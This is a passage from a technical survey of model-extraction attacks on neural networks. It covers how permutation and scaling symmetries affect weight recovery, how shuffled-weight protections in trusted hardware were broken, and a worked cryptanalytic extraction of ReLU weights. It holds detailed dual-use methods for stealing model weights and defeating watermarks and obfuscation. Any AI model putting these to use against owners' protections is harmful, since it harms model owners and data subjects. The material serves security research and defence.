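| What the outputs determine | Not always the individual heads | The heads, up to symmetry | The merged heads |

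The counterexample therefore doesn't protect an owner. An attacker who finds the merged heads can't tell how the owner split them, but still has a layer that computes the same function as the owner's.

### Nearly equal outputs

All of these theorems assume that the outputs are known exactly. Two networks with nearly equal outputs can have very different weights, even after accounting for symmetries. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite an example that works for any depth and any common activation function, provided the first hidden layer has at least three neurons. In it, the outputs of a sequence of networks approach zero on all inputs, so they become almost the same as those of a network with all its weights at zero. Yet the weights in the sequence grow without limit, even if each network is replaced by any other that computes the same function.

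Attention has a similar problem when two heads have almost equal matrices. Moving part of one head's vector to the other then changes the output only slightly, so a small error in the outputs can cause a large error in the recovered vectors. Kim and Kim show that, under suitable conditions and for small enough output errors, the error in the weights is at most a constant times the error in the outputs. But the constant depends on the model and the queries, and it can be arbitrarily large even when the heads are different and their vectors are nonzero.

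## Whether permutation symmetry makes weights harder to recover

The neurons of a 128-neuron hidden layer can be arranged in 128! orders without changing the network's outputs. This means nobody can work out the original order from the outputs, but an attacker doesn't need it to build a functionally equivalent network. The symmetry does complicate some methods, mainly those that train a copy by gradient descent and those that compare the weights of different networks.

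### How much the order is worth

A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output has 784 × 128 + 128 + 128 + 1 = 100,609 weights, or about 3.2 million bits at 32 bits each. Specifying one of the 128! orders of the hidden neurons takes log₂(128!) ≈ 716 bits, about 0.02% of the total.

The outputs reveal none of these 716 bits, because every order gives the same answer to every query. If training started from random weights, all the orders were equally likely to begin with, since nothing distinguishes one position in the layer from another. The attacker's best guess at the order then has about a 1 in 4 × 10²¹⁵ chance of being right, however many queries the attacker sends. Someone who knows the starting weights can do better, but that knowledge doesn't come from the outputs.

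All 128! orders of the hidden neurons are right for an attacker who wants the function. A 716-bit key has about as many possible values, but nobody could search through them for the one that is right. If the attacker guessed weights at random, the symmetry would make success 128! times more likely, so it takes 716 bits off the search instead of adding them. In a ReLU network the attacker can also choose the scale of each hidden neuron, which leaves 100,609 − 128 = 100,481 numbers to find.

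A reordered copy is also as useful as the original for planning further attacks, because any input that fools one network fools the other. Methods that calculate each neuron's weights directly from critical points can list the neurons in any order, as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order.

### Why fitting a copy can fail

An attacker can also send many inputs to the target, record its logits, and train a student network to reproduce them. The symmetry does matter here, because at the start no student neuron corresponds to a particular target neuron.

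Suppose the target has three hidden neurons, A, B and C, and the student also has three. During training, two of the student's neurons may both move towards A. They then split A's outgoing weight between them, and the third has to approximate both B and C. It settles on a mixture of the two, and training can stall there even though the student could match the target exactly.

In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (2023), Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues studied such mixtures in students with fewer neurons than the target. For one smooth activation function and a simple family of targets, they proved that the gradient vanishes at arrangements where some student neurons each copy a target neuron and others average several. The best of these arrangements has only one averaging neuron. In their experiments, training ended either at this arrangement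 or at a point where each student neuron roughly copied a different target neuron. A same-size student with two copies of A is in a similar position, since it is effectively one neuron short.

Duplicate neurons can persist because the neurons are interchangeable. If two neurons have identical weights, the gradient changes both in the same way, so they stay identical. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves this, and also proves that neurons that start out different never become exactly equal in finite time, though they can keep getting closer.

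Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often this happens. They trained networks of up to five hidden neurons without biases, and 10% to 30% of the runs ended with duplicates. Adding biases removed nearly all of these cases, but a related problem remained. The incoming weights of two neurons approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions, and the error falls so slowly that training appears to have finished. These networks were learning a mathematical function rather than imitating another network, but an attacker who fits a copy minimises the same kind of error.

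A wider student has more possible neuron orders but is easier to train, so the number of orders isn't what makes fitting hard. For a target with three neurons, a three-neuron student has 3! = 6 perfect solutions, which are isolated points. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) shows that the paths between such equivalent solutions contain saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the error could still fall. In a four-neuron student, the perfect solutions form 60 flat regions that all connect to one another, because the spare neuron can duplicate another or have an outgoing weight of zero.

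In the 2021 paper, Şimşek and colleagues counted these regions for networks of any width. When the student has only a few spare neurons, the regions where the symmetry can stall training far outnumber those with perfect solutions. When it has many spare neurons, the regions with perfect solutions are more numerous. In one experiment with a four-neuron target, five-neuron students reached a perfect solution from only some of 50 random starts, while 45-neuron students did so consistently.

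### Recovering the target's neurons from wider copies

A wider student may compute the target's function, but it has too many neurons, so its weights don't match the target's. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, found a way to extract the target's weights from several such students:

1. The attacker queries the target and trains wider and wider students until one reproduces the answers almost exactly.
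2. The attacker trains several students of this width from different random starts.
3. The attacker collects the incoming weights of every hidden neuron in every student and groups the similar ones. Copies of a target neuron turn up in student after student, whereas the spare neurons differ from one student to the next.
4. The attacker keeps one neuron from each large group, corrects any remaining linear difference and fine-tunes the result.

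The grouping ignores position, so it doesn't matter that each student has its neurons in a different order. For ReLU networks, the method compares only the directions of the incoming weights, since their lengths depend on an arbitrary scale. For tanh networks, it first flips signs to match a common convention. A deeper network requires a new set of students for each hidden layer.

The researchers tested the method on 150 small artificial targets designed to be hard to imitate. For one target with four hidden neurons, none of 20 four-neuron students reached zero error, but the method recovered the target from students with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. It recovered 118 of the 150 targets from students four times as wide as the target. In 111 of these it also found the right number of neurons, and in the other seven it left at most four extra neurons.

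The method also worked on networks with one hidden layer that had learned to classify real images, although it often left some extra neurons:

| Images | Activation function | Neurons in the target | Neurons recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Softplus plus sigmoid | 256 | 258 |
| Handwritten digits | Sigmoid | 256 | about 276 |
| Handwritten digits | ReLU | 64 | about 72 |
| Small photographs | Sigmoid | 64 | about 68 |
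| Small photographs | ReLU | 64 | about 123 |

The recovered neurons pointed in almost the same directions as the target's. For a digit network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, the recovered copy had four extra neurons in its last hidden layer. The attacker needs logits or probabilities, not just hard labels, but doesn't need the target's training data. In one test, pictures of clothing worked about as well as digits for querying a digit network.

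Larger targets caused a different problem, because the queries gave too few answers to determine so many weights. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, tried to recover a digit network with 512 hidden neurons and about 407,000 weights by querying it with its 60,000 training images. The students closely reproduced the target's answers to these images, but their answers to pictures of clothing were very different from the target's, and their neurons didn't match.

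Tripling the number of queries by adding rotated or flipped digits didn't solve this, and neither did adding random noise. A hidden neuron adds up 784 weighted pixels, so random increases and decreases largely cancel and the neuron's input hardly changes. The answers then reveal little about where its activation function bends. Beiser and colleagues instead added noise that had the same sign at every pixel of an image. With 180,000 such queries, the directions of the recovered neurons matched those of the target's neurons almost perfectly.

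They also recovered a 512-neuron network trained on only 5,000 digits, about one image for every 80 weights. To do this, they made new queries by stitching nine image patches into a grid and adding the same kind of noise. Without extra queries, 5,000 images were enough for only 32 neurons. All these targets had a single hidden layer and an activation function with no symmetries of its own, which the researchers chose for simplicity and numerical accuracy.

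Permutation symmetry therefore means this kind of attacker has to do some extra computation, because they need to train more than one student, each several times wider than the target. Nobody has shown that the method works on large networks. Martinelli and colleagues attribute this mainly to the computation needed to bring a big student's error close enough to zero.

### Comparing the weights of different models

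The order of the neurons matters more to an attacker who already has the weights and wants to learn about the training data by comparing them with those of other models. In membership inference, for example, a white-box attacker can train shadow models and look at how their hidden neurons respond to members and non-members. But neuron 17 in one model may have the same function as neuron 302 in another, so a classifier that learns which positions matter in the shadow models will rely on the wrong neurons in the target. Attacks on outputs don't have this problem, because the score for "dog" is in the same position in every model.

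Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, measured the effect on a network that classifies small photographs. They used only the activations of its second-to-last layer, which has 500 neurons, and scored each attack on the usual scale where guessing gives 0.5:

| How the attacker learned to recognise members | Score |
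|---|---|
| From the target itself, with some members already known | 0.805 |
| From shadow models with the target's starting weights | 0.750 |
| From shadow models with other starting weights | 0.509 |
| From the same shadow models after realignment | 0.813 |

To realign a shadow model, the attacker measures how similar each of its neurons is to each of the target's, finds the best one-to-one matching, and reorders the shadow model's neurons to match. A standard algorithm does this quickly. Realigning doesn't change the shadow model's function, but it turns a useless attack into one that works slightly better than the attack that learned from the target itself.

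Most of the misalignment comes from the starting weights. When only the starting weights differed, the average distance between the target's first-layer weights and a shadow model's was 12.1, about the same as after shuffling the target's own neurons (11.8). When the starting weights were the same but the data, the batch order and the other random choices in training all differed, the distance was only 5.2. Neurons therefore tend to keep their original roles during training. An owner who fine-tunes a public model gives every attacker the starting weights, and so a good idea of the neuron order.

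Realignment helped less when the attacker also used outputs and gradients. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the complete white-box attack identified 12.3% of members with realignment and 7.8% without, while an attack on outputs alone identified 7.2%. The gains were smaller on hospital records and negligible on some other data. The photograph network was heavily overfitted, with 99.9% accuracy on its training images and 67.5% on new ones. Still, the result helps explain why white-box attacks based on shadow models had often seemed no better than attacks on outputs.

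Permutation symmetry also makes property inference harder. In this attack, the attacker wants to learn something about the training set as a whole, such as whether 70% or 50% of the faces used to train a smile detector were men's. *Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method. The attacker trains many shadow models on data with each proportion, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their weights. Because every shadow model has its neurons in a different order, it is hard for the classifier to find a common pattern.

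In 2018, Ganju and colleagues solved this by treating each layer as a set. Their classifier applies the same small network to every neuron in a layer and adds up the results, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. According to Stock and colleagues, this made the attack much more successful. Ganju and colleagues also tried sorting each layer's neurons by the sum of their weights, but Cretu and colleagues found that sorting barely helped membership inference. Treating layers as sets didn't help on their photograph network either, perhaps because adding up 500 neurons obscures the signal from each one.

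Ganju and colleagues proposed scaling symmetry as a defence against property inference. An attacker who knows about the defence can counter it by rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to length one before comparing models. Stock and colleagues note that differential privacy offers little protection against property inference, because it limits the influence of each record, not of patterns that many records share.

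Reordering can also help a thief hide the origin of a stolen model. Some owners embed a watermark in the weights and read it with a secret key to prove that a model is theirs. *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026) tested one such watermark on an image generator. A reordering that left the generator's function unchanged reduced the share of watermark bits read correctly from 100% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An owner who still had the original weights could try realigning the stolen model to them before reading the watermark.

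### Secret orders as keys

Some defences use a secret ordering of neurons as a key. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) describes PARDEF, a system that protects models against an attacker who can change a stored weights file so that the network makes mistakes. Before storing the file, the owner reorders and rescales each layer's neurons without changing the network's function. The owner keeps the permutations and scaling factors in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data even from the device's operating system. PARDEF also adds an error-correcting code to the stored weights and averages several slightly noisy runs for each prediction.

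In one test, an attack that altered a few whole channels (groups of weights that act together like a neuron) made the protected network misclassify 18.4% of the images it had previously got right. Without the secret reordering and scaling, but with the other two protections, it misclassified 67.6%. A secret order alone can't explain the difference if the attacker studies the stored file, because the most sensitive channels are just as easy to find in their new positions. Scaling may contribute, since it alters how much damage a change of fixed size does, but the test removed both together, so their effects can't be separated. Attackers who adapted to the defence raised the success rate to between 51% and 60%, compared with 93% for an unprotected network.

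The key can still hinder an attacker who planned changes on an ordinary copy of the model and must find the same channels in the stored file. The channels in a 64-channel layer can be arranged in more than 10⁸⁹ ways. Duan and colleagues say that this makes targeted tampering harder, but they don't claim cryptographic secrecy. The key doesn't prevent copying, because the stored file is a complete network that computes the owner's function, and a thief can run it without the key.

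To prevent copying, the model's owner has to store weights that don't work on their own. Trusted execution environments are too slow to run a large model, so several systems do the heavy multiplications on the device's graphics processor with shuffled weights, then put the results back in order inside the trusted environment. *MirageNet* (2026), for example, keeps the permutations and their inverses inside the trusted environment. The device's owner can read everything on the graphics processor, but would need the permutations to assemble a working network.

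By size alone, such a permutation would be an excellent key. The orders of 64 channels amount to about 296 bits. But the attacker doesn't have to try them one by one if the model started as a public one, because fine-tuning usually changes each neuron only a little. Suppose two neurons of the public model have the incoming weights (3, 1) and (1, 2), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.1). The owner doubles the weights of one, halves those of the other and swaps them. The attacker measures the cosine similarity between each exposed vector and each public one, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

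| Exposed weights | Similarity to (3, 1) | Similarity to (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 1.05) | 0.66 | 0.998 |
| (6.2, 1.8) | 0.999 | 0.68 |

Swapped neurons are easy to match by comparing the directions of their weight vectors, which scaling leaves unchanged. For 128 neurons, this takes 16,384 pairwise comparisons instead of a search through 128! orders. Cretu and colleagues realigned their shadow models in essentially this way.

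*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that *Game of Arrows* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison against five widely used protection schemes. An earlier attack, in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), had already matched the shuffled filters of a system called ShadowNet to those of public models. Wang and colleagues then designed a stronger scheme, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each neuron's weights. This changes the weights' directions, so a simple comparison fails.

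Liu, Ouyang and colleagues also broke ArrowCloak. All the neurons share the same secret vector, so it stands out when the attacker analyses the whole weight matrix. The attacker removes it and then matches the neurons as before. In six tests, this recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order without any queries, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The designers had argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as learning with errors, a well-known problem in cryptography. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but they had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equations in a similar form.

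Hiding the weights with more secret vectors protected the function better, but not the order. With 512 vectors, the attack still recovered 99.98% of the order, while the rebuilt model's agreement with the original fell to 48%. The remaining protection came from the added vectors, which also increased the trusted environment's workload.

Changing the key often, as Kerckhoffs wanted, doesn't help much either, because the underlying weights stay the same and every new key gives the attacker another disguised version of them. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) aligned several such versions and combined them to remove the added masks. Fine-tuning the result on a small number of the model's own answers then produced accurate copies of models protected by combinations of permutation, scaling and the usual masks.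 *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need to match neurons with a public model. It exploits a system's reuse of a fixed set of noise vectors to recover a language model's secret permutations layer by layer.

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a scheme that mixes the rows and columns of each weight matrix. On average, it reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to about what an attacker could achieve with queries alone, though they tested it only against their existing attack. No scheme of this kind can do better, because the device still has to answer its user's queries, and an attacker who works from the answers can put the neurons in any order.

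## Recovering weights from exact numerical outputs

An attacker who sees a ReLU network's exact logits can work out the weights of individual neurons from the places where the output bends, without training a copy. Researchers have used this method to recover networks with one hidden layer almost perfectly. Among deeper networks, they have completed the whole recovery only for small ones.

### A worked example

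Take again the network with two hidden neurons whose symmetries were described earlier:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

The attacker knows the architecture but none of the weights, and begins by searching along a line for a critical point. Suppose the line consists of the inputs (t, 1). Two queries close together give the slope at any t. At t = 0, the output is −1 and falls by 2 per unit of t. At t = 3, the output is again −1 but rises by 1 per unit. If the output bends only once in between, the bend must be where the lines through these two points meet. They meet at t = 1, where both equal −3. The attacker queries (1, 1) and gets −3, so this is a critical point. If the output had been different, it would have to bend more than once, and the attacker would have divided the interval and tried again.

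This check can give a false positive. Both neurons switch between t = −1 and t = 5, but the lines extended from the two ends meet at t = 4, where the output matches the prediction even though it doesn't bend there. Carlini and colleagues used this shortcut in their 2020 attack and found such coincidences rare.

Next, the attacker measures the slope on each side of the boundary that passes through (1, 1). It is (1, −7) on one side and (−2, −1) on the other. The lower neuron is on at both places and contributes equally to both slopes, so subtracting them removes it:

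(1, −7) − (−2, −1) = (3, −6) = 3 × (1, −2)

This leaves the upper neuron's incoming weights, (1, −2), multiplied by its outgoing weight, 3, which gives (3, −6). The neuron's weighted sum is zero at the critical point, so the bias b must satisfy 3 × 1 − 6 × 1 + b = 0, and b = 3. Both weights and the bias are three times too large, but this is harmless because of scaling symmetry. The attacker's copy will have an outgoing weight of 1 instead of 3.

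A negative factor would change the neuron's behaviour. Subtracting the slopes in the opposite order would have given the attacker a neuron with weights (−3, 6) and bias −3, which switches along the same line but is on where the real neuron is off. To determine the sign, the attacker has to find out on which side of the line the real neuron is off.

The attacker can find the sign by changing the upper neuron's weighted sum while keeping the lower neuron's fixed. Another critical point gives the direction (2, 1) for the lower neuron. Moving along (1, −2) leaves 2x₁ + x₂ unchanged, and so the lower neuron's value too. At (0.9, 1.2) the output is still −3, but at (1.1, 0.8) it is −1.5, so the upper neuron must be on at (1.1, 0.8). Since 3x₁ − 6x₂ + 3 is positive there, the attacker has the right sign.

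Only the output layer is left. The attacker can now calculate both hidden values for any input, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

| Input | Hidden values in the copy | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 and 3 | −3 |

The constant is therefore 0 and the outgoing weights are 1 and −1. The recovered network, ReLU(3x₁ − 6x₂ + 3) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), equals the original on every input.

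In practice, the attacker usually measures the bend directly by computing f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x), the same quantity used in the attack on convolutional networks. A small step s in x₁ alone gives 3s, and the same step in x₂ gives 6s. These results reveal the sizes of the two entries but not their signs. A step of s in both inputs at once gives 3s, whereas entries with the same sign would give 9s, so the signs are opposite.

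### Removing a layer and repeating

If the network is deeper, the attacker recovers the first hidden layer, uses it to calculate that layer's outputs for any input, and then attacks the remaining layers as a smaller network.

A search along a line finds critical points from every layer, without showing which layer each point comes from. To sort them, Carlini and colleagues ran the first-layer calculation on every point and looked for vectors that were proportional to each other. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give proportional vectors, whereas the researchers expected points from deeper layers to give unrelated ones. To find each neuron at least twice, the search needs many more than N log N critical points, where N is the number of neurons.

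The attacker also can't set the outputs of a hidden layer freely. At a typical input, about half of the layer's neurons are off, and a critical point reveals nothing about the weights attached to them. The attacker might recover (2, −1, 0, 3, 0) at one critical point and (4, −2, 5, 0, 0) at another, where zeros mark the unknown weights. The entries that are nonzero in both vectors have the same ratio, which suggests that the vectors belong to the same neuron in the next layer. Halving the second vector and merging it with the first gives (2, −1, 2.5, 3, 0). To find the last weight, the attacker follows the neuron's boundary through the input space until the fifth neuron of the preceding layer turns on.

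Recovering the signs took the most computation. Changing one hidden neuron without changing the others in its layer is generally possible only if the layers don't widen, and even then the earlier ReLUs may block the change. Almost all networks of practical interest widen somewhere. For these, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in a layer, testing each on several critical points of a single neuron in the next layer. If the signs are right, some choice of weights and bias makes that neuron's weighted sum zero at all of these points, which almost never happens with wrong signs. This takes few queries, but the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

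### What the 2020 attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture of a ReLU network that computes in 64-bit arithmetic, can send it any numerical input, and receives its complete output. Every step of their attack used only queries to the network.

They judged the results by (ε, δ)-functional equivalence, where δ is the share of inputs on which the error may exceed ε. For δ = 10⁻⁹ they compared the networks on a billion random inputs. For δ = 0 the limit has to hold on every input, and calculating the exact worst case is NP-hard. They instead reordered and rescaled the recovered neurons to match the originals, then calculated how far the remaining differences could move the output. For small networks they could also use an exact optimisation method. These are the limits for δ = 0:

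| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Weights, without biases | Queries | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The network with 128 hidden neurons was trained to recognise handwritten digits, and the attack on it took less than an hour. An earlier attack by Rolnick and Körding on the network with 210 weights needed about 4 million queries and left a worst-case error of about 0.1.

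Carlini and colleagues couldn't match the neurons of some recovered networks to those of their targets, even though the networks' outputs agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on almost every input. They suspected that ReLU networks have symmetries other than permutation and scaling. The hidden symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues later described may explain the mismatch.

The attack clearly succeeded against networks with a single hidden layer. The deeper networks were tiny, with at most 20 neurons in any layer after the first, and the search for signs made the attack impractical on much wider ones.

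### Recovering signs without trying every combination

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the exhaustive search with three polynomial-time methods. Their running time grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each added neuron.

Their simplest method relies on the fact that a neuron contributes nothing to the slope while it is off. In the worked example, the slope at (0, 1) is (−2, −1). The attacker knows the two neurons' directions up to sign and looks for factors c₁ and c₂ such that

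c₁ × (1, −2) + c₂ × (2, 1) = (−2, −1)

The only solution is c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −1, so the upper neuron is off at (0, 1) and the lower one is on. At that point, x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 is negative and 2x₁ + x₂ is positive, so both signs are already right. Solving these equations gives the signs for a whole layer at once. But the solution is unique only if the attacker can change the layer's inputs in at least as many independent ways as the layer has neurons, which is usually possible only in the first few layers.

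For most other layers they used a method called the neuron wiggle. Starting from a critical point, the attacker changes the input slightly in the direction that most affects the target neuron's weighted sum, then makes the opposite change from the same point. One of the two changes turns the neuron on, so its effect reaches the output, and the other leaves it off. The side with the larger change in output is therefore probably the active side.

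The inference is only probable because the other neurons change too. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a layer of d neurons, each of the others typically changes by 1/√d as much as the target. In a layer of 256 neurons, each of the other 255 typically changes a sixteenth as much, and together they change about as much as the target does. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from 200 critical points for each neuron.

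The wiggle is least reliable in the last hidden layer, where a neuron with a very small outgoing weight hardly affects the output, however much its value changes. But the weights between this layer and the output are the same for every input, so the attacker can collect linear equations from many inputs and solve them for all the signs at once.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested these methods on a network that classifies small photographs. It has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. They found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. However, they supplied the neurons' directions, which a real attacker would have to recover first, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can extract a network of this size from its outputs.

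### Why the directions were wrong in deeper layers

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, tested both steps and found that recovering directions had become the bottleneck. In one target, a digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they had recovered only six neurons in the fourth layer after 36 hours. For many neurons, the wiggle method could not determine the sign however many critical points they added, and they recommended exhaustive search for those neurons.

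*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to two mistakes in the method, neither of which matters much in shallow networks.

One problem is that the equations for a neuron's weights may not have a unique solution. Suppose a neuron in the third layer has incoming weights (1, 2, 3) from three neurons that are all on. If only two neurons in the first layer are on, the attacker can change the three neurons' outputs in only two independent ways, which might be raising the first and third together and raising the second alone. The bend then reveals w₁ + w₃ = 4 and w₂ = 2 only up to a common factor, so the attacker learns only that w₁ + w₃ = 2w₂. The weights (1, 1, 1) also satisfy this equation. The original method would return one of the possible solutions, usually a wrong one.

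Another critical point of the same neuron can resolve this. If different neurons are on in the earlier layers at that point, the attacker might learn that w₂ + w₃ = 5w₁. Only multiples of (1, 2, 3) satisfy both equations. Liu and colleagues combine pairs of critical points this way and require more equations than unknowns, so that points from two different neurons almost never appear consistent.

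This problem gets worse with depth, because a single earlier layer with too few active neurons can cause it. In a digit network with eight neurons per layer, the original method had a unique solution at only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points. Combining points made at least 90% of them usable.

The other mistake Carlini and colleagues made was to assume, when sorting critical points, that vectors from deeper layers would not repeat. But two critical points of one deeper neuron may have the same neurons active in every layer between that neuron and the layer under attack. Those layers then act as the same linear map at both points, so the vectors match and appear to come from a neuron in the layer under attack.

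To catch these, Liu and colleagues use the fact that a neuron's boundary bends only where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. For each critical point, they calculate about 100 places where the boundary should cross the part of the network they have already recovered. They then query the target to check whether the boundary passes through these places. If it misses one, it must have bent at a neuron they haven't recovered yet, so the point belongs to a deeper layer. They also discard small groups of vectors and groups that match many of the rejected points. Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, have since proposed a geometric test that doesn't require grouping the vectors.

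False neurons are rare in wide networks because two points rarely activate exactly the same neurons. In the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer, 189 groups contained more than two critical points, and only three of those groups came from deeper layers. The obstacle in wide networks is the computation needed to compare so many critical points with each other.

Liu and colleagues also made sign recovery more reliable. When there are too few equations to solve for the signs, they add the wiggle's most confident results. In their tests on the network with 1.2 million weights, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, and the combined method got none wrong. One wrong sign typically ruins the recovery of the next layer. As in the original experiment, the researchers supplied all the weights of the preceding layers.

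### Results from start to finish

Liu and colleagues then ran all the steps together, using only queries, on three networks with eight hidden layers. They assumed the same attacker access as Carlini and colleagues. Because the size of the outputs varies, they defined ε as a relative error, |f̂(x) − f(x)| / |f(x)|, where f̂ is the recovered network.

| Training images | Neurons per hidden layer | Weights | Weights recovered | Inputs that need no missing weight | Relative error on about that share of inputs |
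|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8 | about 25,000 | 99.90% | 73% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Digits | 8 | about 7,000 | 99.68% | 75% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Digits | 16 | about 14,000 | Stopped in the seventh layer | – | – |

The attack on the photograph network took nearly 20 hours and about 930 million queries. The attack on the smaller digit network took less than two hours and about 300 million queries.

The percentages of weights recovered make the attack look more complete than it was. They exclude weights that never affect the output. Also, in both networks with eight neurons per layer, more than 90% of the weights are in the first hidden layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the last four hidden layers of the smaller digit network, the attack found between 85% and 93% of the weights that affect the output, and the missing ones affect a quarter of the inputs tested. Those inputs came from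 a box that extends 1,000 units from zero in every direction, so hardly any of them resemble digits, and the figures don't show how well the copy classifies real digits.

More queries would recover some of the missing weights but not all of them. Consider a network with one input:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), k = ReLU(2h₂ + v·h₁ − 1)

If v is positive, neuron k switches only at x = 0.5, where h₁ is off, so the bend there reveals the weight 2 but nothing about v. Above x = 1 both k and h₁ are on, and the slope of the output depends on v. Unlike a weight involved in a hidden symmetry, v is therefore not ambiguous, but the existing method doesn't use that slope to recover it. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. One of them, in the seventh layer of the smaller digit network, affected the output for 11% of inputs.

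The new method was still a substantial advance. Foerster and colleagues could not complete the fourth layer of the wider digit network. On the same network, the new method recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every deeper layer when the researchers supplied the preceding layers. When it had to use its own results for those layers, errors built up from layer to layer and it failed in the seventh.

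### How rounding errors grow with depth

A 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits. In the worked example, a step of 10⁻⁶ in x₁ from the critical point produces a bend of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in an output of about −3. Rounding changes each answer by less than 10⁻¹⁵, so the attacker can measure the bend to about nine digits. With 32-bit numbers, which have about seven digits, rounding could change the measured bend by several percent. A larger step would make the bend easier to measure but might cross another neuron's boundary.

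An error in one layer also affects the next, because the attacker uses the recovered weights to calculate the next layer's inputs. In the 2020 attack, errors of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, and errors that large could prevent the attacker from recovering the third.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, proved a limit on this growth for a related attack that uses only labels. The sine of the angle between the recovered direction and the true one is at most 2E/s, where E is the total error from the measurements and the earlier layers, and s is the smallest positive singular value of the exact system of equations. A larger s means the equations determine the direction more firmly. If E is 10⁻⁶ and s is 0.02, the bound is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times E. The attacker therefore needs to choose equations that keep s large, as well as keep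 E small.

After recovering each layer, Carlini and colleagues refined its weights by calculating where a neuron's critical points should be, searching nearby for the real ones, and solving for weights that make the neuron's weighted sum zero at all of them. This typically reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹. In the tests by Foerster and colleagues, however, this refinement took 33 times as long as finding the directions, and they advised against it. Liu and colleagues greatly reduced the work by reusing critical points they had already collected.

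The refinement comes only after a layer is complete, so the attacker still has to find the layer's directions with less accurate numbers. Liu and colleagues improved this stage too, by bringing all the values into the same range before solving, because each recovered neuron has an arbitrary scale and large differences in scale make the equations unstable. This made the weights in the third layer of the smaller digit network about ten times more precise. When they refine the weights, they also ignore critical points where the output hardly bends, because the lines on either side are almost parallel and a tiny error in either slope moves the place where they meet a long way.

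Rounding is still the main obstacle to running the full attack on deeper networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect the required number of digits to grow only polynomially with the size of the network. But extra precision in the attacker's own calculations can't recover digits that the target never computed. The target's owner chooses its numerical precision, and many deployed networks use 32-bit or 16-bit numbers.

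Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, found a way to get more from imprecise answers. Earlier attacks look at one output at a time, although a classifier usually returns a logit for every class. Suppose the example network had another output, 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are its two hidden values. The change in slope at (1, 1) would then be a matrix with one row for each output:

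```
3  -6
2  -4
```

Both rows are multiples of (1, −2), so combining these two measurements of the same direction reduces the effect of rounding without extra queries. Abad and colleagues tested this in 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and weight recovery improved most clearly in 32-bit. The columns are multiples of (3, 2), the neuron's outgoing weights, which a single output would not reveal. Outgoing weights appear directly only for neurons in the last hidden layer. Abad and colleagues leave the signs to existing methods and say that the information in the columns does not directly strengthen a complete attack.

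### Other activation functions

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues considered the use of ReLU the only assumption essential to their attack, because other activation functions might not have sharp bends. Researchers have since extended the attacks to functions that bend differently and to some that have no sharp bends.

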